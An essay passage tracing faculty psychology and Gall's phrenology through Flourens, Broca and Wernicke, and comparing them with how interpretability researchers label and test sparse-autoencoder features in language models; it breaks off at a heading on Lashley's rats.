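# Phrenology, brain localization and the naming of features in language models

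## Mental faculties, brain regions and features of language models

Phrenology was the doctrine that the mind consists of many separate faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that the size of an organ shows in the shape of the skull. The physician Franz Joseph Gall began it in Vienna in the 1790s. Scientists gave up reading skulls during the nineteenth century, but they kept Gall's more general idea of localization, the claim that a mental function depends on a particular part of the brain. Neuroscientists still attach everyday words such as "memory", "language" and "fear" to brain regions. Since about 2023, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have attached similar words to "features", patterns of activity they extract from language models such as Claude. Some critics think this risks repeating phrenology's mistakes. Judging whether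 they are right requires knowing what Gall and his predecessors meant by a faculty and what interpretability researchers mean by a feature.

### Faculties before Gall

A faculty is a supposed power of the mind, such as memory or judgement, that a theorist treats as a distinct cause of behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the practice of listing faculties back to Aristotle, whose first list had only nutrition, perception and mind. From the Middle Ages on, a typical list might contain perception, memory, will, judgement, intellect and imagination. Theorists kept the word for abilities they took to be basic, usually meaning innate and not explainable as a combination of other abilities. No one proposed a faculty of chess, for example. Descartes did not count judgement as a faculty because he thought that judgements come from the will and the intellect working together.

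Christian Wolff, whose textbooks shaped German universities in the first half of the eighteenth century, drew up one of the fuller lists of mental faculties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian Wolff*, he arrived at it by observing his own mind, and divided it into faculties of knowing and faculties of wanting, each with a lower and a higher part. The lower faculties of knowing include sense, imagination and memory, and the higher ones include attention, reflection, understanding and reason. Wolff defined memory as only the faculty by which we recognise that we have had a perception before. He assigned bringing the perception back to imagination, though ordinary speech calls both "remembering". A person who hums last week's tune, believing it to be new, is therefore using imagination but not memory.

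Wolff also distinguished a faculty (*Vermögen*) from a power (*Kraft*). McAndrew's *The Powers of the Soul* explains that, for Wolff, a faculty is a mere possibility of doing something, and a power makes that possibility actual. Someone sitting in a chair has a faculty for standing up and exercises it through a power when they stand. Wolff thought that the soul has no parts and can therefore have only one power, that of representing the world. Its many faculties all work through this power. On this view, "memory" names something the soul can do, rather than a separate power within it. His critic Christian August Crusius objected that this notion of power was too loose because it left open how the power causes its supposed effects.

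The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described several mental powers rather than a single one. In *Preliminary* (1785, in a modernised text of 2006), the opening essay of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, he reserves "faculty" for powers that belong to the mind's natural constitution and calls those we acquire by practice or study "habits". He argues that every operation of the mind implies a power to perform it, but that a power can go unused, as when a silent person is still able to speak. The rest of the book discusses the powers one at a time. According to EBSCO's summary of the book, Reid made no effort to reduce perception, memory, judgement and the others to a common denominator, though he allowed that they may occur in combination.

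"Anna has a memory" can mean that Anna is able to remember things, or that some structure in her does the remembering and explains why she is able to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds both conceptions in the tradition, often mixed together. The second claim needs evidence that the first does not, but it is easy to slide from one to the other because the word stays the same. Leibniz and others complained that faculty psychologists made this slide and then took it for an explanation, saying that we perceive because we have a faculty of perception and reason because we have a faculty of reason. Naming a faculty may be harmless if the name is a placeholder and someone later works out what the faculty does and how, but the critics complained that nobody ever did this.

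### Gall's change

Gall held firmly to the second conception, that a faculty is a real structure with an organ in the brain. But he thought nearly everyone before him had the wrong list of faculties.

Gall thought that musicians have a single musical faculty, and that perceiving the relations between tones, remembering tunes, and judging melody and harmony are ways in which it acts. The mathematical faculty, he thought, has its own perception, memory and judgement. On the traditional view, these are three general powers, which a musician applies to music but could equally apply to law. On his view, memory is an attribute of each faculty and not a separate part of the mind, so it makes no sense to look for its place in the brain. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) quotes a passage in which Gall calls perception and memory "only attributes common to the fundamental psychological qualities".

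The philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied the standard terms for this disagreement, which Gall did not use. A *horizontal* faculty works on all subjects, while a *vertical* faculty works on only one. They are like the rows and columns of a grid with subjects such as music, geometry and cookery across the top and operations such as perceiving, remembering and judging down the side. *Whirring Away*, a review of Fodor's book in the London Review of Books, gives tap-dancing and mental arithmetic as examples of columns. If memory is a row, remembering a number and remembering a dance step are the same process with different contents.

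Gall's final list had 27 faculties. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall's non‐cortical faculties and their organs*, count 26 with organs in the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and one, the reproductive drive, in the cerebellum at the back. Gall thought eight of the faculties were unique to humans. The 27 included music, a talent for poetry, the love of property, and a "carnivorous instinct" that was also a disposition to murder. As Fodor points out, the list mixes skills with inclinations. A person who is bad at music lacks an aptitude for it, but a person can be inclined to murder without being skilled at it.

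Gall took some time to settle on 27 faculties. He published no list before 1810, so Eling and Finger went through accounts of his doctrine from 1802 to 1806, some by people who had attended his lectures and some at second or third hand. One writer counted 22 faculties and another 30. Several of the early accounts include organs below the cerebrum that Gall later dropped. One was for the choice of food, in four small bumps of the midbrain now called the colliculi. Gall reasoned that the front pair is larger in meat-eaters, the rear pair is larger in plant-eaters, and the two pairs are equal in animals that eat both. By 1805 he had removed this organ from his lectures, and in his books he folded the choice of food into the carnivorous instinct, which he placed in the cerebral cortex. Eling and Finger take the changes as a sign that Gall was more open to revision than his reputation suggests.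 That seems fair, but these accounts contain no evidence that the anatomy of the colliculi had turned out differently. Gall had supported the faculty with an apparent match between a structure and a behaviour, and the match no longer counted for much once he redrew the faculties.

Gall's main argument for dividing the mind by subject, rather than into general faculties such as memory, was that people's abilities are uneven. If there were one faculty of memory, he reasoned, someone who remembers music well should remember geometry equally well, which is often false. He concluded that there must be several faculties of memory, since the same faculty cannot be both strong and weak.

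Fodor, who admired Gall's general idea, thought that this argument fails. It shows only that remembering music is a different activity from remembering geometry, which nobody denies. The same faculty might do well in one activity and badly in another, because each activity uses its own mix of faculties and the mix affects the result. In Fodor's example, strong chess players remember the positions of chess pieces far better than they remember other things, which looks like a special memory for chess. But the advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged in ways that make no sense as a game. The players remember the positions because they understand how the pieces could have got there, and people in general remember what they understand. General faculties can therefore produce an ability that looks like the work of a faculty specific to one subject.

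Gall also argued from differences between people. If Jones is good at mathematics and bad at metaphysics, and Smith is the reverse, he reasoned, the two talents must have separate organs. Fodor replies, much as before, that Jones may simply have a mix of general faculties that suits mathematics better. These replies show that a pattern of talents, however striking, is consistent with more than one set of faculties. They don't show that Gall was wrong about vertical faculties, and Fodor went on to defend a version of them.

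Gall lectured at home in Vienna until the emperor banned the lectures in 1802. He went on tour in 1805 and settled in Paris in 1807. His estranged assistant, Johann Gaspar Spurzheim, popularised the name "phrenology", though Gall preferred "organology". In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and concluded that the cerebrum is not divided into the kind of organs Gall described. In 1861 Paul Broca connected a patient's loss of speech with damage to the frontal lobe. Evidence from injuries and, from 1870, from electrical stimulation made localization respectable again. The old psychology of faculties had fallen out of favour along with phrenology, and it returned only after the 1950s, when psychologists began to describe the mind as a system of computing parts. Scanners that measure blood flow or blood oxygen, PET in the 1980s and functional MRI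 in the 1990s, then allowed researchers to map brain activity in healthy people while they performed a task. The naming of parts of language models is the most recent development in this history.

### Activations and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It does this in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each piece of the text. Researchers can read every activation exactly, and can also change activations and rerun the model.

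A single neuron, which is one position in the list, is hard to name because it can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A suggested explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as only a few properties are present at a time.

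If that is right, the thing to look for is the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write x for the list of activations at one point in a text. Then

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a starting point that is the same for every text. Each dᵢ is a direction, a list of as many numbers as x has, scaled to length 1. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of direction dᵢ in x. To compute it, the autoencoder subtracts b from x, takes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, adds an offset, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A *dictionary feature* is one direction dᵢ together with the rule for computing its strength.

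A toy case has two neurons and three features. Let b = (0.5, 0.5), and suppose that on some snippet of text the model's activations are x = (5.6, 4.4). The autoencoder might give the following:

| Feature | Direction dᵢ | Strength fᵢ(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) |

Adding the contributions to b gives (5.5, 4.5), which is close to x but not equal to it, hence the ≈ in the formula.

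But there are more features than neurons, so different sets of strengths can give the same activations. For example, strengths of 5, 4 and 0 also give exactly (5.5, 4.5). Suppose that feature 1 tends to be active on French, feature 2 on legal language and feature 3 on recipes. The first set of strengths then describes the snippet as a French recipe, and the second describes it as a French contract. The activations alone do not determine which is right, so the choice depends on the training rule, which penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths. The first set adds up to 7 and the second to 9, so the rule favours the first. The word "sparse" comes from this preference for small sums, which assumes that only a few properties are present in any one piece of text.

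Bricken and colleagues studied a model with 512 neurons in the relevant layer. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of that layer's activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. They left open whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they took the presence of similar features in different models as a hint that models are made of them.

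### From a feature to a word

The autoencoder gives each feature a direction and a strength but no name, so the label "recipes" for feature 3 has to come from another source.

The usual method is to run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most strongly active, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. The answer is the *feature label*. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, illustrate this with three snippets, one about strong childhood memories, one expressing a deep appreciation for science and one about the rewards of a career. The label is "Personal experiences or opinions", but "first-person reflection" or "sincere positive statements" would also fit. The choice depends in part on who or what does the labelling. Feldhus and Kopf note that labels from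 language models change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them, and that they tend to be too broad.

People read more into a feature's label than the labeling procedure supports. Someone who calls a feature "deception" could be making any of three claims.

1. *About inputs:* the feature is active on text that involves lying or deceit, and on little else.
2. *About function:* the feature does something in the model that the word describes, for instance it makes the model's answers more deceptive.
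3. *About the whole system:* when the feature is active, the model is deceiving someone, or means to.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. When a model accurately summarises a newspaper report of a fraud trial, the feature may well be active, as the claim about inputs predicts, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone. The feature's function in that summary might be to make words like "fraud" and "lied" more probable, a much more ordinary function than the label suggests. If researchers found that amplifying the feature makes the model write falsehoods, this would be evidence about its function, but it would still leave open whether the model has anything like an intention to deceive, or whether the feature's ordinary activity is a sign of one.

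The same division applies to brains. A researcher who links a brain region to "memory" might mean that it is active while people study a list of words, that people need it to recall the list later, or that activity there is a sign that the person in the scanner is remembering something.

The usual labelling method provides evidence only about the claim about inputs, and that evidence is sometimes weak. The passages that activate a feature most strongly show only the extreme end of its range, and at lower strengths it may respond to something else. In one common check, another language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each word of new text, and the predictions are compared with the real values. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this check in 2023 for single neurons rather than dictionary features. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the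 307,200 neurons reached a score of 0.8 out of 1. Other checks test whether the feature stays inactive on text that does not fit the label, and whether it responds to all the text that does.

To test the claim about function, researchers have to change the strength of the feature and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Bricken and colleagues said that a good feature should have an interpretable set of inputs and, as a separate requirement, effects on later computation that are consistent with those inputs. They trained their autoencoder only to reconstruct activations, without using effects on the output, so those effects can serve as a partly independent test. Feldhus and Kopf call tests of this kind the most rigorous available, but found that most automated measures were still correlational.

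The claim about the whole system has less support. Feldhus and Kopf sort the existing tests of labels into five families: prediction of activity, fit with inputs, effect on outputs, similarity to a known correct label, and human judgement. All of them test whether a description suits a part of the model, and none is designed to test whether the model as a whole is in the state that the label names. Yet readers often draw that conclusion from a label like "deception", just as Gall's audiences heard about organs in the brain and drew conclusions about a person's character.

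Evidence about which inputs a part responds to is plentiful and easy to collect in both brains and language models, and most names for these parts are initially based on it. When does this evidence also support a claim about what the part does, or about what the whole system is thinking or feeling?

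## Names based on matching examples

W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, part of a textbook on the history of psychology, describes how Gall, as a schoolboy, resented classmates who got better marks because they were good at learning by heart, and noticed that they all had large, bulging eyes. He later saw the same combination in fellow students at university. According to Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, Gall thought there were too many cases for this to be an accident, and that if a good memory has an outward sign, other talents might have one too. As a medical student he heard a good deal about what the muscles and viscera do but nothing about the parts of the brain, and he came to suspect that heads differ in shape because the brains inside them differ. So he placed his first organ, for verbal memory, in the frontal lobes just behind the eyes, where a large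 one would push the eyes forward.

### Collecting heads

From then on Gall looked for people with an extreme trait and examined their heads for a prominence they had in common. To study theft, he befriended a gang of boys who ran errands for him. He reported that the boys who bragged about stealing had a prominence just above and in front of the ears, where those who disliked stealing were flat. According to Bauerle's *The Pseudoscience of Phrenology* (2026), Gall's evidence for an organ of murder above the ears came from the skulls of meat-eating animals, a student who liked torturing animals, a public executioner and a butcher. Sometimes he started from a single comparison. The Neurocritic's *Franz Joseph Gall (1758-1828), a founding father of phrenology* (2016), a blog post about research on his discoveries, traces the organ of "love of offspring" to a lecture during which he noticed a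 similarity between the skulls of women and monkeys.

By 1802 Gall owned 300 human skulls and 120 plaster casts. He wanted them from people known for bravery, cunning or cold-blooded murder (van Wyhe, *The authority of human nature*, 2002). Vienna's minister of police helped him get the skulls of criminals.

A collection like this can look convincing even if the prominence and the trait are unrelated. Suppose three in ten people have a prominence above the ears, whether or not they steal. A collector who examines 100 thieves will find about 30 who have it, enough for a large collection. To learn whether the prominence is linked to stealing, the collector also has to examine honest people, and would find it in about three in ten of them too.

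The errand boys were better evidence than most, because Gall compared thieves with honest boys. But he already knew which boys stole when he measured their heads, and he could pick any place on the skull where the two groups seemed to differ. Small groups will usually differ somewhere by chance. Gall also never claimed to know the exact boundaries of his organs, as Bauerle notes, so a bump slightly out of place could still count.

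Some people's skulls did not match their characters. If a generous man had a large organ of acquisitiveness, Gall could say that a large organ of benevolence held it in check, or that disease had temporarily impaired one of the organs. W. W. Norton points out that with 27 organs to choose from, he could explain away almost anything. When a cast of the right side of Napoleon's skull did not match his character, one of Gall's followers replied that Napoleon's dominant side had been the left, for which there was no cast. Other followers found Descartes's skull deficient in the regions for reason and concluded that people had always overrated his rationality.

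The name of an organ could also cover very different behavior. *An Account of Dr. Gall's System of Craniology*, a report from 1806, describes Gall's visit to the prison at Torgau, where he met a man serving a sentence for seditious speeches and obstinacy. Gall asked him at first sight why he had resisted his superiors so stubbornly. The upper back part of the man's head was prominent, and Gall located steadiness and the desire for glory there. The report adds that steadiness often degenerates into obstinacy, so the same prominence would have suited a loyal soldier as well as this prisoner.

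One organ might conceivably counteract another, but to make the idea testable, Gall would have had to say beforehand how large an organ of benevolence must be to cancel an organ of acquisitiveness of a given size. Young concludes that Gall's method encouraged him to form hypotheses and find support for them, but gave him no means of falsifying them.

### The organ of the reproductive drive

Gall gave more evidence for the reproductive drive than for almost any other faculty. He placed it in the cerebellum, which lies just above the neck. Eling and Finger (2019) go through his evidence in detail in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. One patient, a young widow, had convulsions that began with heat and tension in the nape of her neck. Gall often held her there during an attack, and felt great heat and a large rounded protuberance. She later told him that she had had irresistible sexual urges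 since the end of childhood, and that her neck felt hottest when they were strongest.

He found many more examples that seemed to fit. Bulls and stallions have thicker necks than oxen and geldings, and male cats bite the female's nape before mating. He told audiences about an insane man who believed he had six wives and whose cerebellum turned out after his death to be "monstrously large". He also cited a bust of the painter Raphael, whose supposed sexual excesses he thought he could see in the back of the head.

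Eling and Finger credit Gall with understanding that different kinds of evidence can support one another. This support is strongest when they can't all be wrong for the same reason, but many of Gall's could be. He rarely saw the cerebellum of the people and animals he described, so he judged its size from the thickness of the neck or the distance between the bony bumps behind the ears. He insisted that castrated animals have thin necks because their cerebellum is small, not because their muscles are. If he was wrong about that, his observations of bulls and stallions aren't evidence about the brain, however many he made.

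At least once, he made a prediction. On his first visit to one hospital, he heard a woman shouting obscenities and declared that he would renounce all his opinions if her skull was not remarkably large at the back. According to the listener who recorded the story, it was. This is better than finding a bump first and a story to fit it afterwards. But "remarkably large" is a loose standard, and the listener didn't record how many of the quieter patients had skulls like hers.

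Gall was much less willing to accept evidence against the name. Several anatomists held that the cerebellum is fully grown by the age of two, long before puberty, and he answered that this did not agree with his observations. When Flourens cut away the cerebellum in birds and saw them stumble as if drunk, Gall replied that experimenters must know the functions of the parts before such operations can teach them anything. On that view, his matching examples had to come first, and experiments could not overturn them.

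He defended this organ until his death, but he gave up others. In their other paper of 2019, Eling and Finger describe an early organ of vital force in the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, based on the fact that cutting the medulla kills an animal at once. Gall hesitantly placed an organ of self-preservation a little higher up, and he told his audience that he had seen abnormalities there in people who had killed themselves. By 1805 both organs had gone from his lectures. In Amsterdam a year later, he said that the deadliness of such injuries did not prove that there was a special organ, and that he had never believed in a vital force. Several of his earlier listeners had written that he taught it, though Eling and Finger think they may have misunderstood him. He still discussed suicide, but now under the disposition to murder.

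Van Wyhe writes that Gall never substantially changed his system after the 1790s. The two accounts are consistent if "the system" means the principles that faculties are innate, that each has an organ, and that the skull shows the organ's size. Gall was much surer of these than of any particular organ. Van Wyhe also notes that Gall usually gave an organ several names at once, to show that he understood its function only roughly, and disliked the single names that Spurzheim introduced. Spurzheim raised the number of organs to 35 and softened the unpleasant names, so that the disposition to murder became "destructiveness", a change that required no new discovery about the brain.

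### The UK Biobank test of phrenology

Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, were the first to test Gall's claims about the skull on a large sample with modern methods. They used MRI scans of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a British health study. From each scan they extracted the outer surface of the head, aligned it with the others, and measured how far it curved outwards or inwards at 40,962 points. They averaged the values over patches about half the width of a fingertip and left out everything below the nose because it varied too much.

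They then looked through UK Biobank's questionnaires and cognitive tests for something to stand in for each of Gall's 27 faculties. They found nothing suitable for four of them: memory for people, mimicry, religion and perseverance. That left 23, of which these are a few:

| Faculty | Measure | Kept in the final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive drive | Number of sexual partners | Yes |
| Verbal memory | Words beginning with "s" produced in a minute | Yes |
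| Murder, carnivorousness | How often the person eats beef | Yes |
| Sense of property | Vehicles in the household | Yes |
| Self-defence | Being a lawyer or judge | No |
| Cunning | Being a scientist | No |

Parker Jones and colleagues chose these partly as a joke, and say they made all the associations "in a spirit of *mirth*". They dropped all the measures based on people's jobs because too few of the volunteers had the job in question. They list twelve faculties dropped for low numbers, which leaves eleven. One of the twelve, mechanical skill, may be on the list by mistake, since its measure was grip strength rather than a job.

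For each remaining faculty, they tested whether curvature at each point on the head was related to the measure, after adjusting for age and sex. Testing so many points produces matches by chance, a problem Gall also had because he was free to choose where to look. At the usual 5% threshold, about 2,000 of the 40,962 points would seem related to any given trait by chance. The researchers therefore set a stricter threshold that accounted for the number of points and faculties tested.

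No result passed the significance threshold. The sample of 5,724 people was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.07, even if every point and every faculty counted as a separate test. The strongest hint of a link with the number of sexual partners was well within the range of chance, and it was at the front of the head, whereas phrenologists had put the corresponding organ at the back.

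Some of these results are limited because their measures were jokes. Finding no bumps in people who eat a lot of beef is hardly evidence against an organ of murder. The number of sexual partners is a more sensible measure, and perhaps the word test is too, though producing words that start with "s" is different from learning a text by heart, the ability Gall had noticed in his classmates.

Parker Jones and colleagues also found a result that does not depend on the choice of measures. They compared the curvature of the scalp with the amount of folded brain surface beneath each point, and the folding accounted for very little of the curvature. This does not exactly test the phrenologists' claim, which was that individual ridges of the brain pushed the skull outwards. But if the shape of the head doesn't follow the shape of the brain, feeling the head can't reveal the size of an organ, whatever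 the organ does. The study left open whether the brain has specialised parts, including parts for some of Gall's faculties, which modern scanning studies have looked for under other names.

### Labelling a feature from its top passages

Interpretability researchers can measure a feature's strength exactly, whereas phrenologists had to guess the size of a brain part from outside the skull. But like phrenologists, the researchers start from extreme cases, usually labeling a feature from the passages on which it is most active. They rank passages by the feature's highest strength in each, keep perhaps the top 20, and mark the words on which it is active. A person or a language model then describes what the passages have in common.

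Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 in much this way to label all the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Other researchers adapted the method to dictionary features.

The passages that suggest a label cannot also confirm it, because the labeller chose the label to fit them. Suppose a labeller could notice any of 10,000 properties in a passage, and each property is present in a third of all passages. Five passages picked at random will then have about 40 properties in common (10,000 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 41), so the labeller could find a theme in them even if the feature had none. Showing the labeller more passages helps, because such a coincidence becomes very unlikely with 20.

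But more top passages won't settle which of their real similarities matters. If all 20 passages are recipes, then they are all about food, they all give instructions, and they all contain quantities. "Food", "instructions" and "quantities" would each fit every one of them. To decide between these labels, researchers need *near misses*, passages that have some of the properties but not others:

| Passage | Food | Instructions | Quantities |
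|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | Yes | No | No |
| Guide to assembling a chair | No | Yes | No |
| Shopping list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemistry procedure | No | Yes | Yes |

If the feature is active on the chair and chemistry examples but not on the review or the shopping list, "instructions" is a better label than "recipes". If it is inactive on all four, "recipes" has passed a fairly hard test.

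Passages that activate the feature only weakly are a good place to look for such cases, since a feature that is strongest on recipes may respond less strongly to other instructions. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers think means "God" but that may also be active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to God. The label may still be right if the activity is too weak to matter to the rest of the model, or if the feature tracks how closely a passage resembles a recipe, with chair assembly lower on the scale. But a labeller who sees only the top 20 passages can't tell these possibilities apart.

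### How automated scores work

Researchers have too many features to check each label by hand, so they use a language model. In *simulation* scoring, the model receives the label and a new piece of text, and predicts how active the feature is on each word, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

If the real strengths on the words "fold the butter in gently" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, a model that has only the label "dairy products" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the label doesn't explain the activity on "in". Strong activations influence a correlation most, so a label can score well while being wrong about the weak ones. Feldhus and Kopf worry that a high score might reflect the skill of the predicting language model rather than the quality of the label.

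*Detection* scoring is simpler. A language model, used as a judge, is given the label and a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The score depends on how often the judge is right, which depends heavily on which inactive passages the researchers include. For example, a feature might be active only on recipes in French but have the label "food". If the researchers test the label on five French recipes and five random passages about football and tax law, the judge gets all ten right. If they replace the random passages with five recipes in English, the judge marks all ten as active and gets only five right, which is no better than guessing. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, credits Ma and colleagues with analysing this bias towards broad labels and proposing inactive passages that resemble the active ones.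 McCann also cites work in which features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from trained networks.

### One label for 101 features

McCann raises the further problem that a label may describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from others. The evidence comes from a public collection of 722 labelled features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Human experts wrote the labels for an earlier project, so the evidence does not directly measure the quality of automated labels. McCann argues that automated labels would probably be worse, since the experts could study each feature at length, but has not checked.

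The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 82% share their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features from 18 layers. These features do not all seem alike. According to the experts' notes, one is active in algebra, another is active in several languages, and others make the words "are" or "were" more likely.

McCann also calculates how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, or about nine and a half yes-or-no questions. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average over all the features is

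Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n ≈ 2.85 bits

where the sum runs over the 235 labels. This is as much uncertainty as choosing between seven equally likely features. The label therefore supplies the other 6.65 bits, or 70% of the total.

The usual scores can't reveal this problem. A judge using the label "plural nouns" to predict one feature may do equally well with the other 100, so all of them will get high scores. McCann proposes a harder test, in which the judge must use a feature's label to distinguish text that activates only that feature from text that activates only a similar one. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet run the test, which would take about 32 times as many calls to the judge as ordinary detection.

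McCann's feature counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and removing the one duplicate mentioned does not bring the total down to 722. More importantly, nearly all the most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the collection seems to come largely from one area of grammar, where labels are bound to repeat. Shared labels are not always a fault, since a model may well have features for plural nouns in many layers, and researchers can tell them apart by layer and number. The repetition causes trouble when someone writes that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" for a task, as if there were only one, or assumes that what they learned about one such feature is true of the rest.

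### Testing labels on new text

A good reply to the comparison with Gall is that researchers can find out if a feature label is wrong in a way he never could. After about ten years of collecting, Gall had 420 skulls and casts, chosen because they belonged to remarkable people or criminals. A researcher who doubts a feature label can run the model on a million randomly selected passages that played no part in choosing the label, and set a passing score before looking at the results. A person or a language model has to read the passages to decide which ones fit the label. This is the slowest part, so in practice tests use samples.

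Researchers who develop labelling methods usually run some test. Feldhus and Kopf list 16 studies that describe parts of language models, and 14 of them also appear in their list of evaluations. Nine of those 14 used simulation scoring. The two missing from the evaluation list both relied on human labellers, and one is the source of the 722 labels that McCann analysed.

No one seems to have counted how often people test a label before relying on it in everyday work. A labelling method with a good average score can still produce many bad labels, and few of the neuron labels from Bills and colleagues scored well. Someone who looks up a feature and finds it labelled "deception" needs to know how that particular label scored, and on what kind of text.

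Researchers can also explain away exceptions, as Gall did. When a feature is active on text that doesn't fit its label, they can call the activity spurious, add "mostly" to the label, or widen the label until the text fits. In the collection that McCann studied, the experts added notes to 70 features, and more than half of the notes contained a qualification such as "mainly" or "sometimes". Such notes are useful, and more honest than a label alone. But researchers need new text to test a revised label, because they used the old text to revise it.

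Nearly all of these tests compare a label with the text on which a feature is active. Only three studies in Feldhus and Kopf's list of evaluations changed the activity inside a model to see whether its output changed as the label predicted.

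## Names tested by damage and stimulation

If a part of the brain does the job its name suggests, an animal that loses that part should do the job badly or not at all. Gall dismissed experiments that tested this, but Flourens used them to argue against him.

### Flourens's removals

Flourens argued against Gall in a short book. In 1846 a medical journal reviewed the English translation, *Phrenology Examined*, and quoted it at length, although the reviewers were phrenologists.

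Flourens reported that he could cut a considerable piece from the front, back, top or side of an animal's cerebral hemispheres without the animal losing any of its faculties. As he cut away more, its intelligence weakened as a whole, and past a certain point it disappeared. Under Gall's theory, cuts in different places should have removed different faculties, such as courage or the love of offspring. Flourens never saw an animal lose one faculty and keep the others, so he concluded that feeling, judging and willing all depend on the hemispheres as a whole.

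Gall placed the love of offspring in the lobes at the back of the brain and considered it one of his two surest results. Flourens replied that birds and most mammals lack these lobes but still care for their young.

But Flourens did divide up the rest of the brain. He assigned coordinated movement to the cerebellum, breathing to the medulla, and sight to the colliculi, the small bumps where Gall had once located the choice of food. His experiments counted against Gall's map but supported the more general idea that different parts of the brain do different things.

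Flourens's evidence that the hemispheres have no divisions was weaker than his evidence about the cerebellum. A bird's staggering is easy to see, but it is much harder to see that a hen has become a little less cautious or has a worse memory for places, and Flourens had no fine tests for such changes. His animals could not speak, so his experiments could not reveal a loss of speech. When an experimenter removes a part and notices no loss, the part may have no special job, or the experimenter may not have tested for it.

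The reviewers found his objections serious but not decisive. They were more troubled by their fellow phrenologists, who had raised the number of organs from 27 to more than 200.

### Broca's and Wernicke's patients

One of Gall's ideas, that speech depends on the frontal lobes, survived Flourens's criticism. The French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud defended it, and in 1861 his son-in-law, Ernest Auburtin, described a test of it to the anthropological society in Paris. A man named Cullerier had shot himself in the forehead, leaving part of his brain exposed. While Cullerier talked, Auburtin pressed lightly on his frontal lobes with a blade, and Cullerier stopped talking until Auburtin lifted it.

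According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, the surgeon Paul Broca had just come back from this meeting when he saw a dying patient, Louis Victor Leborgne. Leborgne had been in hospital for 21 years, since losing his speech at 30, and could say little except "tan". His right side had also become paralysed. At the autopsy Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe. After seeing more such patients, he concluded that producing speech depends on the rear part of the lowest fold of that lobe, now known as Broca's area.

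The evidence from Broca's patients supported Gall's principle but not his map. Gall had placed the memory for words just behind the eyes, but the damage to Leborgne's brain was further back, and Broca came to think that only the left side mattered for speech.

In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients with nearly the opposite problem. They spoke fluently, though often with the wrong words, and understood little of what they heard. Their damage was towards the back of the left temporal lobe, near the ear. Wernicke proposed that the two areas work together through a connecting pathway. He predicted that damage to the pathway alone would leave speech and understanding fairly good but make it hard to repeat what someone else had said, and clinicians later found such patients. Gall had given each faculty its own organ, but in Wernicke's theory even repeating a word requires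 several areas and the connections between them.

### Single and double dissociations

*Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* treats these two groups of patients as a success for psychology, because a shared kind of damage explains why their symptoms go together. Simplified, the pattern is:

| Damage | Fluent, grammatical speech | Understanding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Left frontal (Broca's patients) | Impaired | Mostly spared |
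| Left rear temporal (Wernicke's patients) | Mostly spared | Impaired |

Either row alone is a *single dissociation*, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. This is weak evidence for separate parts, because one ability may be more demanding. Suppose that speaking and understanding draw on the same resource, and that speaking takes 80 units and understanding 50. A patient left with 60 units after a stroke could understand but not speak.

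The two rows together are a *double dissociation*. No amount of damage to the single resource could stop understanding but spare speech, so the second group of patients rules out this explanation. The two abilities must depend on at least partly different things.

A double dissociation doesn't show what the separated functions are. A patient could have halting speech and good understanding after damage to an area that plans grammar or to one that controls the tongue. Jonas and Kording even produced selective losses by removing transistors from a simulated microprocessor, although nobody would take those transistors for faculties.

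The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned in 1874 that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. Damage to one part of the brain can stop a function that other parts perform, if they depend on the damaged part. Jackson also noticed that patients who could not say what they wanted might still swear when they were upset. The undamaged parts of the brain must have produced this speech, so a patient's behavior after a stroke is evidence about those parts as well as the damaged one.

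### Lashley's rats

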